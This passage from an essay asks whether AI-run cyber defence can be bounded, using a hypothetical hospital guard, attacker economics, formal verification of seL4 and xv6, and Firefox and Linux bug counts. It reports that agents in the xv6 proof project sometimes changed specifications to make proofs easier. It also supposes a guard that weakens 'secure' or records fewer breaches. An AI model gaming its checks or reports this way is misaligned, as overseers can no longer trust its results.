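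These are good reasons to expect attackers to win more often for some time, but weaker reasons to think that defence has no stopping point. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang themselves make an exception for frequently updated software. A hospital with a 60-day delay needs faster repairs, and a guard that searched twice as hard for flaws would mostly lengthen the list of repairs.

### Flaws that only the owner can recognize

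Some flaws can't be found from the code alone. Saxe (2026), in *Even superintelligent AI can't just fix all the security bugs*, imagines a program that should show patient records only to doctors with US citizenship, but also shows them to nurse practitioners with US citizenship. Nothing in the program states the rule, so an AI could read every line and still not know whether the nurse practitioners' access was a mistake or intended. Sometimes a person first has to decide what the rule should be.

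An attacker doesn't need to know the rule. Someone who steals a nurse's password to get patient records only has to notice that the records open, while the defender has to know that they shouldn't. Saxe adds that modern programs often depend on systems at other organizations, which don't share their code. Many attacks also don't need a flaw in a program. Saxe describes a worm that persuades people to hand over their passwords and card details, then uses these to pay for more computing power and copy itself.

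This is a serious problem for Holley's claim that defenders can find every defect. Mozilla compared its model with expert researchers, but neither can find a flaw by reading code that doesn't show what its owner intended.

The argument offers much less support for unlimited optimization. An AI guarding a hospital could read its software a thousand times without learning who is supposed to see patient records, and would do better to ask the person in charge of them. The hospital has a limited number of these access rules, although they change and answering each question takes someone's time.

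### From a moving workload to unlimited effort

Suppose the hospital keeps its target at 1 in 1,000 while attackers put in more effort every year. Let *d*(*a*) be the least effort that meets the target when attackers put in effort *a*. Under Anderson's law, *d* grows in proportion to *a*, while with independent layers it grows only with the logarithm of *a*. In both cases *d* grows without limit if *a* does, so the guard's work keeps increasing even though its target is fixed. On this argument, a guard that must always be ready to do more has to optimize without limit, even though its goal sounded bounded.

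In *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, Breunig (2026) argues that to secure a system, a defender must spend more tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for) finding exploits than attackers will spend using them. He compares this to the "proof of work" behind some cryptocurrencies, where success depends on how much computation each side can buy.

Breunig drew on the UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, in which Anthropic's model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens, which Breunig prices at $12,500, and the model was still making progress when it reached that limit. Crosley reports in *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* that, by July, the institute had counted four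 publicly released closed models that could complete the same attack, the best of them in 7 of 10 attempts. Kimi K3, which anyone can download, had completed it in 1 of 10.

Attacks have also become much cheaper. In December, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into a harder network in every completed run, although the network's designers had not planted a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The models ran with their safeguards switched off and no security team watching, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

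These tests show that more tokens can take an attacker further through a network, but not that there is always another flaw to find. The programmer who blogs as antirez argues that proof of work is the wrong analogy. Enough computation will always solve a cryptocurrency puzzle, but a program has a limited number of meaningfully different states, and a model eventually stops finding new ways to examine them. After that, success depends on how intelligent the model is. His example is a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that depends on several separate mistakes. He argues that a weak model could run forever without understanding how they combine.

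The Zero Energy results fit this view, since the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time and both newer models succeeded every time. If antirez is right, a guard can finish the search its current model is capable of, then start again when a better model appears. The work would grow each time this happened, and would end if better models stopped finding anything new.

More effort also doesn't require more extreme measures. A guard can check a thousand times as much code without gaining any new powers. Mild optimization rules out searching for extreme ways to score higher, but it doesn't limit the hours of routine work. A longer search does give the guard more chances to discover a loophole, though, such as recording fewer breaches.

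### What limits attackers

Attackers' effort does have a limit if they want to make a profit. Breunig himself says that the market value of an exploit sets the cost of defending against it. Suppose patient records are worth $1 million to a gang, both sides pay the same price for an hour of AI work, and Anderson's law holds with *K* equal to 1. Once the defender has spent about $1 million on testing, another hour of attack costs the gang more than it can expect to gain. Cheaper AI doesn't change that figure, because the same money then buys more testing as well as more attacks.

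An attacker who doesn't care about profit is much harder to stop. If a foreign intelligence service will spend $1 million whatever the odds, holding its chance of success to 1 in 1,000 takes $1 billion of testing under the same assumptions. The sum is finite, but no hospital could pay it. The makers and users of a product can share the cost, though Breunig notes that widely used software is also more valuable to attack.

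Time can limit even a government's attacks. Lohn points out that an attack may have to succeed before a crisis ends, so a defender sometimes needs only to delay it. Some analysts think Russia's cyberattacks during its 2022 invasion of Ukraine had limited effect because the attackers had too little time to prepare. AI could weaken this limit by speeding up preparation.

Attackers also risk detection. Each failed attempt can reveal their methods or help investigators trace them, and Lohn notes that victims may respond with arrests, sanctions or force. The AI Security Institute's April test left out this risk, since it had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. But attackers can search publicly available code for flaws on their own computers, where the hospital can't notice them. Fear of retaliation doesn't always deter attackers either, and Lohn cites as examples WannaCry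 and NotPetya, two worms that caused widespread damage in 2017.

So far, attackers seem to be using AI mainly to exploit known weaknesses. In early November 2026, experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered weaknesses (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but said none of the weaknesses involved were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). A hospital can still stop many of these attacks with ordinary precautions.

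The pressure towards extreme measures would be greatest if ordinary precautions stopped being enough and the target stayed the same. The guard could then meet the target only by cutting the hospital off from the outside world or going after the attackers. Anderson saw a similar pressure on whole countries, arguing in a postscript after the attacks of 11 September 2001 that local protection was not enough and that deterrence and retribution might be unavoidable. His precedent was the suppression of piracy, which took more than a century of treaties and naval campaigns and the overthrow of several governments. A hospital's guard should not attempt anything like that, so it would have to report that it could no longer meet its target and leave the next step to people with the authority to take it.

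## The case that defence must be redesigned to be bounded

If a guard reports that it can no longer meet its target, the hospital can change what the guard has to protect. On this view, defence is unbounded for most current systems, but engineers can choose designs that give it a limit. That limit is always relative to a specification (an exact statement of what a system must and must not do), a threat model (a statement of which attackers the defence should withstand and what means they have) or an attacker's budget.

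### Anderson's escape routes

Anderson considered whether several different assumptions would change the calculation that Paddy beats Brian. It would make little difference if only 1 percent of the million bugs mattered for security, because Paddy could recruit 100 volunteers or trade flaws with other attackers.

A single fix might also remove many bugs at once. Anderson's example is the stack overflow, in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory, which can let an attacker take control. If half of the critical bugs are stack overflows, a new compiler (the tool that turns source code into a runnable program) might remove them all. That would only double the time Paddy needs to find a bug, but if nearly all dangerous flaws belonged to a few such classes, a few fixes could achieve more than decades of searching.

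The most promising route is to make the security-critical part small enough for testers to find all its bugs. Windows 2000 had about 35 million lines of code, so a million bugs would be one every 35 lines. At that rate, a program of 8,700 lines would have about 250. If the time to find each bug shrinks in proportion to the code, each would take about 250,000 hours to find instead of a billion. With 10 million hours a year, Brian would then almost certainly find them all. Real bugs vary in difficulty, so he would do worse than this, but he would no longer be hopelessly behind.

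Anderson doubted that such a small core would arrive soon. Engineers had understood the idea since the early 1970s, but a minimal core makes applications harder to write, and companies like Microsoft win customers by attracting developers.

### Staying inside a safe set

Even a flawless core is useful only if attackers cannot get around it. Computer scientists study this kind of guarantee with safety games. A guard and an attacker move a system from state to state, and the current state determines which of them chooses the next move. The guard wins if the system never reaches an unsafe state, however long the game continues.

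The winning set, *W*, is the set of states from which the guard can always stay safe. It is the largest set of safe states in which the guard always has a move that stays in the set and the attacker has no move that leaves it.

To compute *W*, an algorithm first marks the unsafe states as lost. It then marks every attacker state with at least one move to a lost state, and every guard state whose moves all lead to lost states. It repeats this step until there is nothing new to mark. The unmarked states are *W*.

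Here is a small game for the hospital:

| State | Who moves | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Guard | Password only; Password and phone code; Remote login closed |
| Password only | Attacker | Normal; Intruder on staff computer |
| Password and phone code | Attacker | Normal; Intruder on guest Wi-Fi |
| Remote login closed | Attacker | Normal |
| Intruder on guest Wi-Fi | Guard | Password and phone code (after removing the intruder); Slow investigation |
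| Intruder on staff computer | Guard | Slow investigation |
| Slow investigation | Attacker | Normal; Breach |
| Breach | Nobody | Breach |

Breach is lost from the start. Slow investigation is lost because the attacker can move from there to Breach. Intruder on staff computer is lost because the guard can only begin a slow investigation. Password only is lost because the attacker can move from there to Intruder on staff computer. The marking then stops, and *W* consists of Normal, Password and phone code, Remote login closed, and Intruder on guest Wi-Fi.

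Suppose the guard always picks a move that stays in *W*, without looking for the best one. Every reply by the attacker also stays in *W*, so the guard always has another move that stays there. *W* contains no unsafe state, so a breach never happens, and no strategy can do better than that. A satisficing guard can therefore choose the milder option of asking for a phone code, which protects the records just as well as closing remote login. Extra attempts don't help the attacker, because *W* already allows for every move in the game, in any order.

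The guarantee fails if the attacker has a move that the game leaves out. Suppose attackers can phone the help desk, pretend to be a doctor and get a new phone code. This adds a move from "Password and phone code" to "Intruder on staff computer". Both "Password and phone code" and "Intruder on guest Wi-Fi" are now lost, and the guard's only safe policy is to keep remote login closed. But the hospital could remove the extra move by requiring staff to collect new codes in person, which would make the milder option safe again.

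### A limited budget for damage

A safety game treats every unsafe state as equally unacceptable, but a hospital may be able to tolerate some damage. Bansal, Chatterjee and Vardi (2021), in *On Satisficing in Quantitative Games*, studied games in which every move has a cost. One player tries to keep the total low and the other tries to raise it. Later costs count for less, at a rate set by a discount factor *d* greater than 1. If the costs are *w*₀, *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on, the total is

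*w*₀ + *w*₁/*d* + *w*₂/*d*² + …

An optimizer looks for the lowest total it can guarantee, while a satisficer only checks whether it can keep the total at or below a threshold. Bansal and colleagues proved that adapting the standard optimizing method to do this check saves no time in the worst case. But if *d* is a whole number, they can turn the check into a safety game. For fixed costs and a fixed threshold, solving that game takes time proportional to the number of states plus the number of moves. The standard method can take time proportional to the product of those two numbers.

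Suppose that *d* is 2, that the hospital suffers either 0 or 1 unit of damage each month, and that it will accept a total of 1. Each month, the guard can subtract any damage from the remaining budget and double what is left, because damage counts half as much the following month. The budget starts at 1. If the first month passes without damage, it rises to 2, which is enough to cover a unit of damage every month from then on, since 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2. If there is damage in the first month, the budget falls to 0, and any further damage would exceed it. The guard therefore has only four situations to track, and must avoid the last: 1 left, 0 left, safe forever and over budget. If *d* were 1.5, the remaining budget could take infinitely many values, so the problem could not be reduced to a finite game in this way.

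The researchers tried both approaches on about 290 games with random costs. The optimizing program solved only games with fewer than 200 states, while the satisficing program solved some with more than 50,000. Satisficing also combines more easily with other goals, such as eventually restoring access to every doctor the guard locks out. Earlier work had shown that optimization can be combined only with very simple goals.

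These results make a satisfactory strategy easier to find, but they don't guarantee that one exists. They also fit the hospital poorly in several ways:

- A whole-number discount factor must be at least 2. With yearly steps, a breach ten years from now would count for less than a thousandth of a breach today, which is a strange way to value a goal the hospital wants to maintain.
- The games involve no chance, so a target of 1 in 1,000 has no direct equivalent.
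- The guard must know every state and every move. If each of 300 computers can be either clean or compromised, the network has 2³⁰⁰ states, about 10⁹⁰, and even a method whose running time grows in proportion to the number of states is useless.

Redesign can help with the last problem. If the hospital isolates its computers so that a break-in on one cannot affect another, the guard can solve 300 small games instead of a single enormous one.

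### What the seL4 proof covers

A mathematical proof can cover more states than any computer could list. The best-known example in system software is the proof of seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel is the small innermost part of an operating system, which controls memory and keeps programs from interfering with each other. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives seL4's size as 8,700 lines of C and about 600 lines of assembly code. The original proof took about 20 person-years, and the proof files now total roughly 200,000 lines.

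The proof connects several descriptions of the kernel, from an abstract one of what each operation should do, through a more detailed one of how, to the C code itself. It shows that the code never does anything the abstract description rules out. A program called a proof assistant checks every step, so nobody has to trust the people who wrote the proof. Later work added guarantees of confidentiality and integrity, according to *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026).

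When Gerwin Klein and colleagues published the original seL4 proof in 2009, they assumed that the compiler, the assembly code and the hardware were correct. Even with guarantees about memory, one program might still learn another's secrets from how long operations take. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) discusses work on preventing such leaks, known as time protection, and on the gap between the kernel and the programs that run on it.

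At the hospital, a verified kernel could stop a compromised web browser from accessing the memory of the patient-records program, but it could not stop the records program from showing a file to the wrong person.

### Proofs written by AI

At twenty person-years for 8,700 lines of C, verification covered 435 lines per person per year, which is far too slow for most software. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) argued that AI would make verification much cheaper. Language models sometimes write invalid proofs, but this does little harm because the proof checker rejects them and the model has to try again.

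Some early attempts in 2026 had partial success. A small model trained by Zhang and colleagues proved about 52 percent of 660 theorems from the seL4 project. The system in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* proved 77.6 percent of a different set of seL4 theorems.

By October, AI agents had helped verify an entire kernel. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used them on xv6, a teaching system from MIT whose kernel has 6,657 lines of code. The project took 102 days, including the time to build the framework, and produced about 1.6 million lines of proof. The proof covers the compiled kernel, so it does not depend on a correct compiler. Among other things, it shows that no program running on the system can corrupt the kernel's memory. The work also found ten bugs in the kernel. Whenever the researchers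 changed the code, an agent repaired the proofs within several hours, so keeping the guarantee up to date took much less work than establishing it.

Other projects have proved narrower properties of widely used software. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. The approach resembles Anderson's idea of removing a whole class of bugs at once. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs rule out crashes and memory errors at 239 points where data enters the libraries. They cover any input under 64 MB and assume a simplified model of a computer. They do not rule out other kinds of bug.

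Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, proved several security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. One property limits what an attacker who steals today's keys can learn about past messages. The proofs cover one-to-one messaging rather than the whole Signal library (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*, 2026).

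These projects weaken Anderson's commercial objection, because developers did not have to rewrite their software to suit the proof. The Signal code was unmodified, and xv6 needed only bug fixes and a few minor changes. But proof size is still a problem. The xv6 proof has about 240 lines for each line of the kernel, and at that rate a proof for a system the size of Windows 2000 would need more than 8 billion lines.

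### Mistakes that a proof checker cannot catch

A checker can confirm that a proof establishes a theorem, but not that the theorem is useful. Late in the xv6 project, an agent revealed that the theorem about recovering files after a crash was empty, because it assumed that the computer started with a fresh disk after every reboot and so had nothing to recover. An agent had recorded the problem in a long design document that the researchers had not read in full. Earlier, agents had sometimes changed a function's specification to make the proof easier. A guard ordered to prove its network secure could likewise comply by weakening the definition of "secure".

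People therefore still have to read the specifications. For Signal, about 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and rules for how the processor behaves. Checking these specifications and rules is a large but finite job, and attackers cannot make it longer by trying harder.

The model of the hardware can also be wrong. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a bug in the RISC-V processor model they relied on. The bug let one processor restore memory access that another had just withdrawn. They also list important gaps in their result, in particular that it does not rule out one program leaking data to another. The hospital would need this guarantee, because it counts any unauthorized reading of patient records as a breach.

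The software that checks proofs can also have bugs. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that AI agents have found flaws in the checker used by Lean, a popular proof assistant. Lean's developers responded by adding new checkers, including one that Claude wrote and proved consistent under close human supervision. That proof relies on the original checker and on the consistency of set theory, and a compiler bug could still make the new checker fail. To reduce that risk, the developers made a version in another programming language, which is another example of defence in depth, since a compiler bug would go unnoticed only if it affected both versions.

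### When the precondition fails

Saxe gives an example of a proof that remains true while an attacker gets in. Suppose someone proves that a program can execute any data that meets a certain definition of "safe" without revealing secrets, changing protected files or gaining extra privileges. The program then downloads data from a trusted website and executes it. If an attacker has taken over the website, the data may not meet that definition, and the proof only covers data that does.

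The hospital could easily make this mistake with a scanner that installs any update from its manufacturer. Engineers could remove the precondition by making the program check the data itself, or by running it in a sandbox that stays secure whatever data the program receives. The xv6 proof takes the second approach. A user can run an unverified program in a sandbox, and the kernel stays intact whatever that program does, although the program can still print anything on the screen.

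Some preconditions are harder to remove because they concern people. A proof that only authorized staff can open a record is of little use if the list of authorized staff is wrong. Unwritten rules, like the one in Saxe's example of the nurse practitioners, are just as difficult, because a proof can cover a rule only after someone has written it down. Bugs that break unwritten rules also rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect, according to Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026).

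Saxe concludes that specifications never capture everything people want, and that security will always need "good-enough engineering" alongside proofs. This is a strong objection to trying to prove a whole hospital secure, but a weaker one to proving a few properties of a small core and using other defences for the rest.

### Making attacks cost more than they return

A defender can also set a limit based on what the attacker stands to gain. In *The worst truism in information security*, Gaynor rejects the defender's dilemma and argues that defenders are winning as long as finding and exploiting a flaw undetected costs more than the protected assets are worth.

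Measures that remove no flaws, such as sandboxes and monitoring, count towards this standard. Defenders can also reduce the value of what an attacker could steal, for example by storing passwords in a scrambled form that is hard to reverse.

If an attack costs *C* and succeeds with probability *p*, and success is worth *G* to the attacker, the attack loses money on average when *pG* < *C*. This condition does not include the hospital's own losses. A breach might cost the hospital $10 million in lawsuits and repairs, but the defence only has to make the attack unprofitable for a gang that could sell the records for $1 million.

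The defender has to estimate all three quantities, and Gaynor warns that mistakes can be dangerous. A hospital that underestimates its attackers may calculate carefully and still wrongly conclude that it is secure. Gaynor's example is a defender who plans for amateurs and then faces the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency.

### The Gordon-Loeb rule

In 2002 Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, of the University of Maryland, approached the same problem from the defender's side. Suppose a firm faces a breach with probability *v* if it spends nothing more on security, and a breach would cost it *L*. Spending *z* lowers the probability to *S*(*z*). The firm's net benefit is

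[*v* − *S*(*z*)] × *L* − *z*

The firm should stop spending when the next dollar saves only a dollar, as in the rule from Libicki and colleagues. Gordon and Loeb showed that, for two broad families of *S*, spending at this point never exceeds 1/*e*, or about 37 percent, of the expected loss *vL*.

The figure is easy to derive when each dollar removes the same fraction of the remaining risk, so that *S*(*z*) = *v*e^(−*kz*), where *k* measures how effective the spending is. Spending is best when the next dollar saves a dollar, so *kvL*e^(−*kz*) = 1, which gives *z* = ln(*kvL*)/*k*. If we divide by *vL* and write *x* for *kvL*, the best spending as a share of the expected loss is ln(*x*)/*x*. Its maximum is 1/*e*, at *x* = *e*.

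If the hospital faces a 10 percent yearly chance of a $10 million breach, its expected loss is $1 million a year and it should spend at most about $368,000. At the value of *k* that makes spending this much worthwhile, the remaining risk is 3.7 percent a year, 37 times the hospital's target.

The rule assumes that the firm makes a single decision and cares only about average losses. It also assumes that those losses are not catastrophic, that extra spending brings diminishing returns, and that the likelihood of an attack does not depend on how well the firm defends itself. The original version counts only the firm's own losses. In a 2015 extension, Gordon, Loeb and colleagues added harm to others, such as hospital patients whose records leak. Including that harm can make the best level of spending much higher.

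The 37 percent ceiling also does not hold for every *S*. In 2006 Jan Willemson constructed a case in which a firm should spend up to 50 percent, and by slightly relaxing the assumptions he found cases close to 100 percent. In 2012 Yuliy Baryshnikov and Marc Lelarge separately proved that the ceiling holds if the logarithm of *S* is convex. This condition means that no dollar removes a larger fraction of the remaining risk than the dollar before it.

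Redesign can easily break that condition. Suppose the hospital could eliminate its $1 million expected loss by replacing its records system for $900,000, and replacing half of it would achieve nothing. Buying the new system would save $100,000 on average, even though it costs 90 percent of the expected loss. A hospital that treated 37 percent as a universal limit would reject the project that could eliminate its expected loss.

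### Attackers who do not seek profit

Both economic approaches are less useful against a spy who wants one politician's medical file or a saboteur who wants the hospital to close. In Gaynor's condition, *G* is then whatever the attacker is willing to pay, and the hospital cannot look that up in a market.

The Gordon-Loeb rule fails in a different way because it treats the threat as fixed. A determined attacker may answer better defences with more effort, so that each dollar of defence achieves less and *k* falls. The rule always gives a stopping point, but a strong enough attacker can push *kvL* to 1 or below. Even the first dollar of defence then saves at most a dollar, so the best spending under the rule is zero.

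Reducing what an attacker can take may work better. If the hospital deletes records it no longer needs, nobody can steal them from its network, whatever their budget or motive. But it still has to keep its current patients' records, which are probably the ones a spy wants most.

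## Whether the flaws in software can be used up

Defenders can delete old records so that attackers have less to steal, and can fix the software flaws that attackers use to steal the rest. Holley expects defenders to find every flaw eventually, but the evidence so far is less encouraging. A single tool finds fewer new flaws the longer it searches the same code, but better tools and methods have then found many more, and programmers keep adding new ones. In 2026, defenders also found flaws much faster than they could fix them.

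The number of flaws that people find each month is a poor guide to how many are left. Suppose a program still has *R* flaws, and an hour of searching has a small chance *q* of finding any particular one. Then *e* hours of searching turn up about

*e* × *q* × *R*

new flaws. If developers fix half the flaws and then search three times as much, they will find 50 percent more than before, even though the program is safer. A better tool raises *q* and has the same effect. A rising count is therefore compatible with a shrinking supply. A falling count is good evidence that flaws are running out only if people are searching at least as hard as before, with tools at least as good.

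### Four earlier studies

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2005), Eric Rescorla used public vulnerability records to test whether discoveries in a given piece of software became rarer as it aged. He could not rule out that the rate of discovery stayed constant for years. If it did, the people finding and fixing flaws were barely reducing the supply. Publishing a flaw also tells attackers about it before every user has installed the fix, so Rescorla saw no good reason to believe that finding and fixing flaws reduced the total harm from attacks. But he had no measure of how hard people were searching, and more intense searching each year could have hidden a shrinking supply.

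Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter found a clearer trend in *Milk or Wine* (2006). They followed the OpenBSD operating system for seven and a half years and traced each reported flaw to the version that introduced it. About 62 percent of the flaws were already there when the study period began. Reports of these old flaws became rarer over time, as they should if the supply is shrinking. But the decline was slow, and the median lifetime of an old flaw was at least 2.6 years. If the supply halved every 2.6 years, removing 99.9 percent of it would take about 26 years, and attackers could exploit the remaining flaws in the meantime.

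In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied more than 200 zero-day exploits. The exploits and the flaws behind them lasted 6.9 years on average before becoming public. In a typical year, outsiders discovered about 5.7 percent of the flaws in a stockpile. An attacker could therefore expect to keep using an exploit for years, and a defender who found a flaw was unlikely to have found one that a particular attacker held.

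In *Fuzzing* (2020), Marcel Böhme and Brandon Falk ran fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time, to measure how many more machines it takes to find more bugs. With twice as many machines, a defender can find the same bugs in half the time. But to find more bugs in the same time, the defender might have to double the number of machines for each extra bug.

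If a program's easiest bug turns up in 1 of every 2 random inputs, the next in 1 of every 4, the next in 1 of every 8, and so on, testing a thousand inputs will reveal about 10 bugs, and testing a million will reveal about 20. Anderson's law follows the same pattern, because if the failure rate falls as *K*/*t*, the total number of bugs found grows only with the logarithm of *t*.

Attackers, like defenders, need more effort to find each new bug. If the defender in this example has tested for *t* hours and an attacker tests for *a* hours with the same tool, the attacker can expect to find about log₂(1 + *a*/*t*) bugs that the defender missed. That is one bug if they put in equal effort, and 0.14 if the defender puts in ten times as much. To bring the number down to 0.001, the defender has to put in about 1,400 times as much effort as the attacker. A defender can therefore stay ahead of a weaker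 attacker without finishing the search. But the calculation does not cover a new tool that makes the hard bugs easy to find.

### Firefox under repeated search

AI models that can read code turned out to be such a tool. Mozilla fixed an average of 21.5 security bugs a month in Firefox during 2025. It fixed 61 in February 2026, 76 in March and 423 in April, according to a chart that Willison (2026) reproduces in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*.

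Two searches with Anthropic's models explain much of the rise. Mozilla used Claude Opus 4.6 to find 22 flaws, which it fixed in Firefox 148. It then used the more capable Claude Mythos Preview to find the 271 it fixed in Firefox 150, so the first search had left many flaws undiscovered. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity, meaning that an attacker could exploit them if someone just visited a malicious page, according to Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month*.

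Besides the stronger model, Mozilla credits better ways of directing the models and filtering their output. Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox* reports that the first experiments were small searches for ways out of the sandbox. Later, Mozilla ran many virtual machines at once and assigned each a particular file. For memory errors, the model had to keep working until it triggered an alarm in a separate error-detecting tool. This left fewer than 15 false positives in total.

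Much cheaper models could also find some of the flaws. The security consultant Davi Ottenheimer connected two such models to his own search program and found eight vulnerabilities in two minutes for 75 cents. Two of the eight matched flaws that Mythos had found. He criticized Mozilla for not showing what Mythos could find that cheaper models and existing tools could not. If many of the 271 flaws were this easy to find, attackers could have found them too, and fixing them was more urgent than one might assume from the price of a frontier model.

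The best test of Holley's claim is what happened after April, when developers and outsiders kept searching Firefox with newer models. The available figures are:

| Period | Flaws | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 21.5 a month | All security bugs fixed |
| February 2026 | 61 | All security bugs fixed |
| March 2026 | 76 | All security bugs fixed |
| April 2026 | 423 | All security bugs fixed |
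| Late September 2026 | 76 | Vulnerabilities listed for one update |
| 27 October 2026 | 167 | Vulnerabilities listed for one update |
| Early November 2026 | 81 | Previously unknown flaws found by one model |

The September figure comes from Antipov (2026), in *Mozilla насчитала 76 уязвимостей в Firefox и почти половину назвала критическими*, and the October one from Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026). Mozilla rated 108 of the 167 October flaws as high severity and none as critical, the highest level.

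Neither figure can be compared directly with April's. Firefox now has a new release every two weeks (OpenNET, *Релиз Firefox 159*, 2026), so a month brings about two. Mozilla also used to group the memory errors its own staff found under a single number, but now publishes each one separately (Braun and Kerschbaumer, *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, 2026). Braun and Kerschbaumer warn that such counts are not a reliable measure of security. Even so, two releases a month like October's would bring more than 300 fixes, which is below April's peak but about 15 times the average for 2025.

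The last row of the table is closer to a real test, because a newer model was searching code that Mozilla had already searched thoroughly. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown flaws, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). Mythos found 271, more than three times as many, which fits the idea that the supply is shrinking. But OpenAI may have searched less than Mozilla, and some of the 81 may be in code written after April. Mozilla was also fixing other flaws in the meantime, so the total found since April is well above 81. People were still finding flaws too, and in July Mozilla (2026) credited outside researchers with several high-impact ones in Firefox 153, including a way out of the sandbox.

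In the April search, Mythos repeatedly tried to escape the sandbox with a technique that had worked for outside researchers in earlier years. Every attempt failed because Mozilla had since redesigned Firefox to freeze the objects that the technique tampers with. The redesign eliminated a whole line of attack, which the search for individual bugs has not yet done.

### Linux and the effect of changing the method

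In one search of the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system), the searchers changed their methods more than their models. WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026* (2026) summarises a keynote at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, in which Yan Shoshitaishvili of Arizona State University described searching the kernel with his undergraduate students. The team compared itself with Mythos, which had reportedly found 479 vulnerabilities in the kernel. Using earlier GPT models from OpenAI, the team found about 300.

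The researchers attribute the difference to Mythos's workflow, the way it organizes a search. They built similar workflows around three GPT models and found about 600 vulnerabilities. They then trained the models on the properties of known vulnerabilities and found about 1,000. A defender who had stopped at 300 because the search was no longer finding more would have missed at least 700. Attackers can improve their methods in the same way, so the point where one method stops finding flaws is a poor guide to how many others could still find.

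Official counts of the kernel's CVEs (numbered entries in a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities) also rose. TechSpot's *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* (2026) reports about 500 per release for versions 6.9 to 6.19, about 1,000 from version 7.0 and more than 1,500 for version 7.2. Most were minor or affected obsolete parts of the kernel. Maintainers (the developers who look after software) removed some old drivers and one subsystem that had contained dozens of CVEs. Deleting code nobody needs is an easy way to use up its flaws, but it leaves those in the rest of the kernel's roughly 40 million lines.

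TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds says 'huge' Linux kernel updates are now the status quo* reports that in August, Linux's creator called oversized updates a "new normal". In November, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026), he said the lead developer of eBPF, a part of the kernel that runs small sandboxed programs, had told him that fixes were now coming in faster than new reports. Torvalds thought most other areas had not reached that point, but that the trend might be starting to reverse. This shows that the backlog in one area is shrinking, but not that new flaws are getting harder to find, because fixes can also outpace reports when developers work faster.

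A small, heavily studied program should run out of flaws sooner than a kernel. One candidate is curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), curl's developers had received 34 published reports from an Anthropic scanner that sends its findings without human review. The developers decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. A strong model would be expected to find only minor flaws in a program that has few left. But the 19 rejected reports could also mean that the scanner is unreliable, in which case its failure to find anything serious is less reassuring.

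The number of recorded flaws (CVEs) across all software was still rising fast. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen 2026) reports that VulnCheck, a security company, had counted 100,222 new CVEs by 13 November 2026. A second tracker had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Another tracker, Zero Day Clock, had counted 57,883 in the first eight months of 2026, or about 7,200 a month. If these counts are comparable, the monthly rate has since more than doubled, to about 16,000.

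VulnCheck attributes most of this growth to AI-assisted searching. Part of the longer-term rise is due to more organizations being able to issue CVE numbers. The totals also include products that nobody had examined closely before, so they are weak evidence about whether a repeatedly searched product will run out of flaws. They do show that software as a whole is far from running out.

### When two searchers find the same flaw

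If flaws are running out, different searchers should find the same ones more often. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) says that one model is increasingly likely to find what another has found. For this reason, Anthropic is changing how long it waits to publish the details of a flaw after privately telling the software's maintainers, which gives them time to fix it. The document says that a 90-day wait made sense when a flaw could stay private for months. Starting in January 2027, Anthropic will wait 30 days for serious flaws and 45 days for others.

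Anthropic's public records are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Between 8 September and 2 November, the number of findings marked as duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670. VulnCheck attributes this to flaws going unfixed for so long that other people find them. But Anthropic updates these records in large, infrequent batches, so much of the rise may reflect when it entered the duplicates. The 1,670 duplicates are about 4 percent of all the findings Anthropic lists. If they are all among the 7,349 findings it has made public, they are about 23 percent of those.

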